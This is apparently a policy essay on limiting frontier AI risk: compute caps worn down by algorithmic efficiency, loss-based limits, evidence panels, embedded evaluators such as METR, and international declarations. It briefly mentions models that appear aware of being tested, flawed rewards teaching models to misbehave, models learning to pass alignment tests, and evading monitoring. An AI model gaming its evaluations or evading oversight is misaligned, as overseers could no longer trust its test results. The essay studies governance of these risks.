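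A cap on each training run doesn't limit the industry's total compute, because it applies separately to each developer, or even each model. Governments could instead cap the total and divide it among developers. A total of 10^27 operations a year, for example, would give ten developers 10^26 each. Unlike shares of risk, these shares would add up exactly, and an inspector could check whether a company had exceeded its share.

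### How efficiency wears down a cap

The objection to any fixed cap on compute is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three lower estimates, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year.

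The table shows what these rates would do to a cap of 10^26 operations.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the cap allows after three years, in today's terms | Annual reduction needed to keep the cap equally strict | Time until 10^25 operations achieve what 10^26 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 × 10^26 | 67% | 25 months |
| 4 times | 64 × 10^26 | 75% | 20 months |
| 6 times | 216 × 10^26 | 83% | 15 months |

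Even at the lowest rate in the table, a cap that took governments three years to negotiate would be 27 times looser by the time it took effect. A carbon budget doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of CO2 emitted three years from now will cause about as much warming as a tonne emitted today.

In December 2026, Anthropic gave direct evidence that this had already happened to the 10^26 threshold. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

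Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concludes that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss highly capable models. McCandlish adds that relying on it kept the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That expected effect makes the recommendation more credible, although the efficiency claim also flatters the company.

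The lower threshold would not stay strict for long. SB 53 became law about 14 months before Anthropic published these figures. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a developer could by the end of those 14 months match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about an eighth as many. Cutting the threshold tenfold would therefore do little more than restore its original strictness, and at the same rate of improvement it would need another tenfold cut in early 2028.

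*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, a secret project becomes easier. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. The user guessed that even a developer with the newest methods would need about 10^26 to match Claude Fable 5, released in June. If so, a cap might still keep the most dangerous abilities out of reach for a while, but nobody outside the companies knows for how long.

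### Could another measure replace compute?

OpenAI's chief scientist wants to base common limits on pretraining loss. A developer that trains more efficiently gets a lower loss from the same compute, so efficiency gains don't loosen a limit on loss the way they loosen a limit on compute.

Kaplan's objections to it are still strong, and some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, which is better than o3's 0.902 because lower is better. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 only 137, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A limit on loss between those two values would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

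Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. And if a limit on loss restricted only the first stage of training, developers would probably put more effort into the second, reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a flaw in how developers reward a model can teach it to misbehave. 机器之心 reports that in an automated test of four recent Claude models, the one with the weakest first stage had the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the one with the strongest had the best (2.67). The evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan concedes, partly because the best-scoring model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

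Kaplan would track several measures together, including loss, capabilities after all training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up research. These would describe a model better than any single number. But regulators can't add one company's test scores to another's and compare the sum with a limit, so these measures don't provide a total budget to divide among developers.

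A cap on a developer's total compute, including experiments, would be closer to a carbon budget than a cap on single training runs. It would probably also lose its effect more slowly, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. With fewer chips, they could run fewer experiments, and efficiency would presumably rise more slowly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who describes companies "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best ways to train models, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

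Such a cap would have to distinguish the chips a company uses for research from those it uses to answer customers' questions, and stop companies from renting extra chips elsewhere. It would also have to shrink every year to offset any remaining efficiency gains. To decide how much to lower it, a regulator would need figures on training efficiency that companies normally keep secret from competitors.

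## Who could set a benchmark for AI and check developers against it?

Before a regulator can enforce a limit on AI risk, somebody has to assess the danger, choose the limit and work out what it requires of each company. Different bodies do these jobs in climate policy, but each AI developer still does most of them for itself.

### Four jobs

A fourth job is to decide which companies pass. The SBTi leaves this to its subsidiary, SBTi Services. The table shows who does each job for climate and who might do it for AI.

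| Job | Who does it for climate | Candidates for AI | What the candidates lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | IPCC | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Developers' confidential evidence |
| Choose the limit | Governments | Governments | Agreement |
| Translate it into a test for companies | SBTi | Standards bodies, EU AI Office | A limit to translate |
| Decide who passes | SBTi Services | Government AI institutes, outside evaluators | A test to apply and, in most cases, a right of access |

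If one body did all four jobs, it could raise the temperature limit whenever too many companies failed, and outsiders would struggle to notice. When the SBTi loosened its rules in 2026, anyone could calculate how much weaker the new rules were, because the SBTi does not control the carbon budget.

### How separate are the SBTi and its validator?

The last two jobs are the least separate, because the SBTi owns SBTi Services outright. Companies also pay for validation. According to Robiou du Pont and colleagues, these fees made up 48% of the SBTi's budget in 2023, and the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation supplied another 45%. They argue that companies can manipulate the numbers more easily when choosing among several methods from a body they help fund.

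The SBTi could easily afford to reject any single company. The number of companies with validated targets rose from 2,079 to 4,204 during 2023, according to SBTi (2024). If those roughly 2,100 new companies paid all the fees, each supplied about 0.02% of the SBTi's budget on average. But a looser standard would attract more applicants and therefore more fees, so the SBTi has more financial incentive to loosen its rules than to approve any one company's inadequate target.

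The SBTi has taken several steps to protect its independence. It moved validation into a separate entity in 2023, which its *Corporate climate action gets a boost with upgrade to target validation* (2023) describes as recognised best practice for assurance bodies. It also announced an independent Validation Council. Its *Conflict of interest statement* says that staff or board members with a conflict may have to withdraw from a decision, and that the trustees, the technical staff and the subsidiary's board each have their own policies. SBTi's *How we are funded* says that money from companies has no influence on decisions about their targets. It puts validation fees at 24.6% of income in 2024, about half the share that Robiou du Pont and colleagues give for 2023, though shares of income and budget may not be directly comparable.

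These safeguards are reasonable, but they mostly protect individual verdicts. Excluding a conflicted employee from one company's case would not have prevented the SBTi's worst governance dispute, which was about the rules. In April 2024, its board announced that companies would be able to use carbon credits, which are certificates for emissions cuts or removals made elsewhere, against their scope 3 emissions. Staff objected publicly. Takeshi Kuramochi, a member of the SBTi's Scientific Advisory Group, said the board had "basically dumped 'science' into trash bin", as quoted in NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science*.

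### Who could assess the evidence?

Two international efforts already do for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it summarises the evidence without recommending policies. The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members must produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", almost the same wording as the IPCC uses. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

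Neither body can demand documents from a company. The IPCC manages without that power because the research it needs is public, and any laboratory with the right instruments can measure the CO2 in the air. But much of the best evidence about frontier AI comes from unreleased models and internal records.

The science is also much less developed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing and verification before there is much to verify. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, an expert panel could usefully describe the disagreements, but couldn't yet give governments anything like the TCRE, the figure that converts tonnes of CO2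 into degrees of warming.

### How close are governments to a common limit?

The 1992 UN climate convention committed countries to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. Governments formally adopted a 2°C limit only in 2010. AI policy is still where climate policy was before 2010, since the countries that promised in Seoul to set shared thresholds have not done so.

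French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the latest attempt on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the resulting Paris Call, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

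The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating models, shared technical standards, and publication of their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. These measures would help whoever assesses the evidence or checks developers, but the Call sets no limit on risk. Developers also commit to having ways to shut down their models, including during training.

Two qualifications weaken the declaration. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most obvious authorities are American, and the US government has not signed. The French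 group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can put the subject on the agenda but cannot make governments agree.

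Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to promote international norms, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, as described in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because it includes both the United States and China.

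Burnham also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That identifies an outcome to avoid but sets no limit on how likely it can be, so almost every developer could sign such a statement, including one that thought it had a 5% chance of losing control.

### Who could turn a limit into a test?

If governments agreed on a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe, a technical body would have to specify which capabilities are dangerous at that level of risk, which safeguards each one requires and how to test them.

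International standards bodies are one candidate, and ISO already has a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. A company can get certified by showing that it has a process for managing AI risks, but the standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Standards bodies also tend to take years to write a standard, which is too slow for tests that models soon outgrow.

The EU AI Office, which already sees developers' full frameworks, is better placed. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also let the Commission write binding common rules if the AI Office found the Code inadequate. The Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so it would first have to reverse that judgment. If it then wrote numerical rules without an international limit to start from, it would be both choosing the limit and translating it into rules.

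### Who could check the developers?

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for their governments. Both at first relied on agreements with developers, and Britain still has no dedicated AI law that would require companies to cooperate. Private evaluators also depend on invitations from developers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

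In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and began embedding evaluators in their companies. The table gives the terms they announced. The OpenAI column is based on the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
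| Access | Office space, equipment and internal tools, much like the company's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can remove | Information in predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information |
| Other control | Anthropic decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI can ask for delays |

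Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

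METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in a November study, using a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

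For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. The work began in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on that information. It therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much evidence is missing, but they can't check what METR inferred from it.

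Redactions had mattered less in an earlier exercise. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess misalignment risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment concerned research methods, which are especially valuable to competitors, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive. But governments that want to limit the speed of AI research will need evidence about those methods.

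A committee of the British Parliament has already asked for the unredacted report or the missing information, and on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide either. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic would presumably refuse the UN panel too.

### Is METR independent enough?

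Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

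METR's conduct is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. It published findings unwelcome to Anthropic, including criticism of the company's risk report. But a bank can't end its supervision just because it dislikes an examiner's report, and SE Gyges is right that METR lacks that kind of authority.

METR and the SBTi have nearly opposite weaknesses. Donations fund METR, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission. The SBTi relies partly on companies' fees but could lose almost any one company and still operate. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that lost access to two or three would have little left to evaluate.

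The pool of experts is also small. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If METR helped the AI Office write a test and then assessed developers against it, those two jobs would be about as closely linked as they are at the SBTi.

A law could solve the access problem by giving evaluators a right to enter, see the evidence and share it in confidence with a regulator. Developers could pay for this through a compulsory levy, as long as they couldn't choose the evaluator or withhold the money. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

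Access would not make different evaluators' results comparable. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods are a problem, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Results also depend on the software around a model, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. A common test would have to specify all of this.

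### Should regulators or developers choose the limit?

Governments have a better claim than developers to decide how much risk is tolerable, because a catastrophe would harm many people who have no say in a developer's decisions. According to the OECD's summary, experts at the 2025 Paris summit acknowledged that deciding how safe is safe enough involves value judgements, which a precise probability can conceal. They wanted developers, researchers, civil society and the public to take part alongside governments.

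Leaving the choice to companies could also delay an official limit. Robiou du Pont and colleagues cite research finding that voluntary environmental programmes have sometimes weakened government rules, and that companies have used their own targets to argue against being regulated.

Developers can reply that they understand their models far better than any ministry. A regulator without their data might require safeguards that accomplish little, or overlook a danger that the developer's own staff have noticed. A government that hosts a leading developer may also favor a lenient limit for fear of losing a technological race.

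Much of this disagreement disappears once setting a limit is separated from checking whether developers meet it. HSE didn't need a reactor's blueprints to set its limit on the risk to a plant's neighbours, because it could compare that risk with everyday dangers. It needed operators' data only to check whether a particular plant met the limit. Similarly, a parliament could choose a limit on AI risk without seeing trade secrets, and the law could require developers to give the standard-setter and the evaluators the information they need.

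Even a legitimate institution needs an accepted way to translate a global limit into a limit for one company, as a Dutch case against the oil company Shell shows. In 2021 a court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, which matched the cut needed globally. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no sufficient consensus on a percentage for an individual company. Courts trying to apply a general limit on AI risk to a single developer could easily face the same problem.

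### Would an official limit permit too much risk?

A company that learns it is well below the legal limit may decide it can take more risk. Suppose a government limits each developer's annual risk to 10 in 100,000, and three developers have risks of 2, 5 and 40 in 100,000.

| | Careful developer | Average developer | Careless developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 2 | 5 | 40 | 47 |
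| Everyone moves to the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Only the careless developer changes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The limit reduces the total even if the safer companies rise all the way to it. But if the careless developer had started at 12 instead of 40, the total would have been 19, and the same reaction would raise it to 30. The objection is therefore strongest where most developers are already much safer than the law requires.

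A duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, like the one in British industry, would address this because it still applies below the upper limit. The two safer developers would have to keep any safeguards whose cost was justified under that test. Courts could also continue to hold a developer liable for harm even if it stayed within the limit.

There is no official limit on risk, so most laws already let developers take whatever risk their own frameworks allow. A duty to reduce risk below a limit would be harder to enforce than the limit, because somebody would have to judge what each further safeguard would cost and achieve. The outsiders best able to judge that now are evaluators to whom the developers have chosen to give access.
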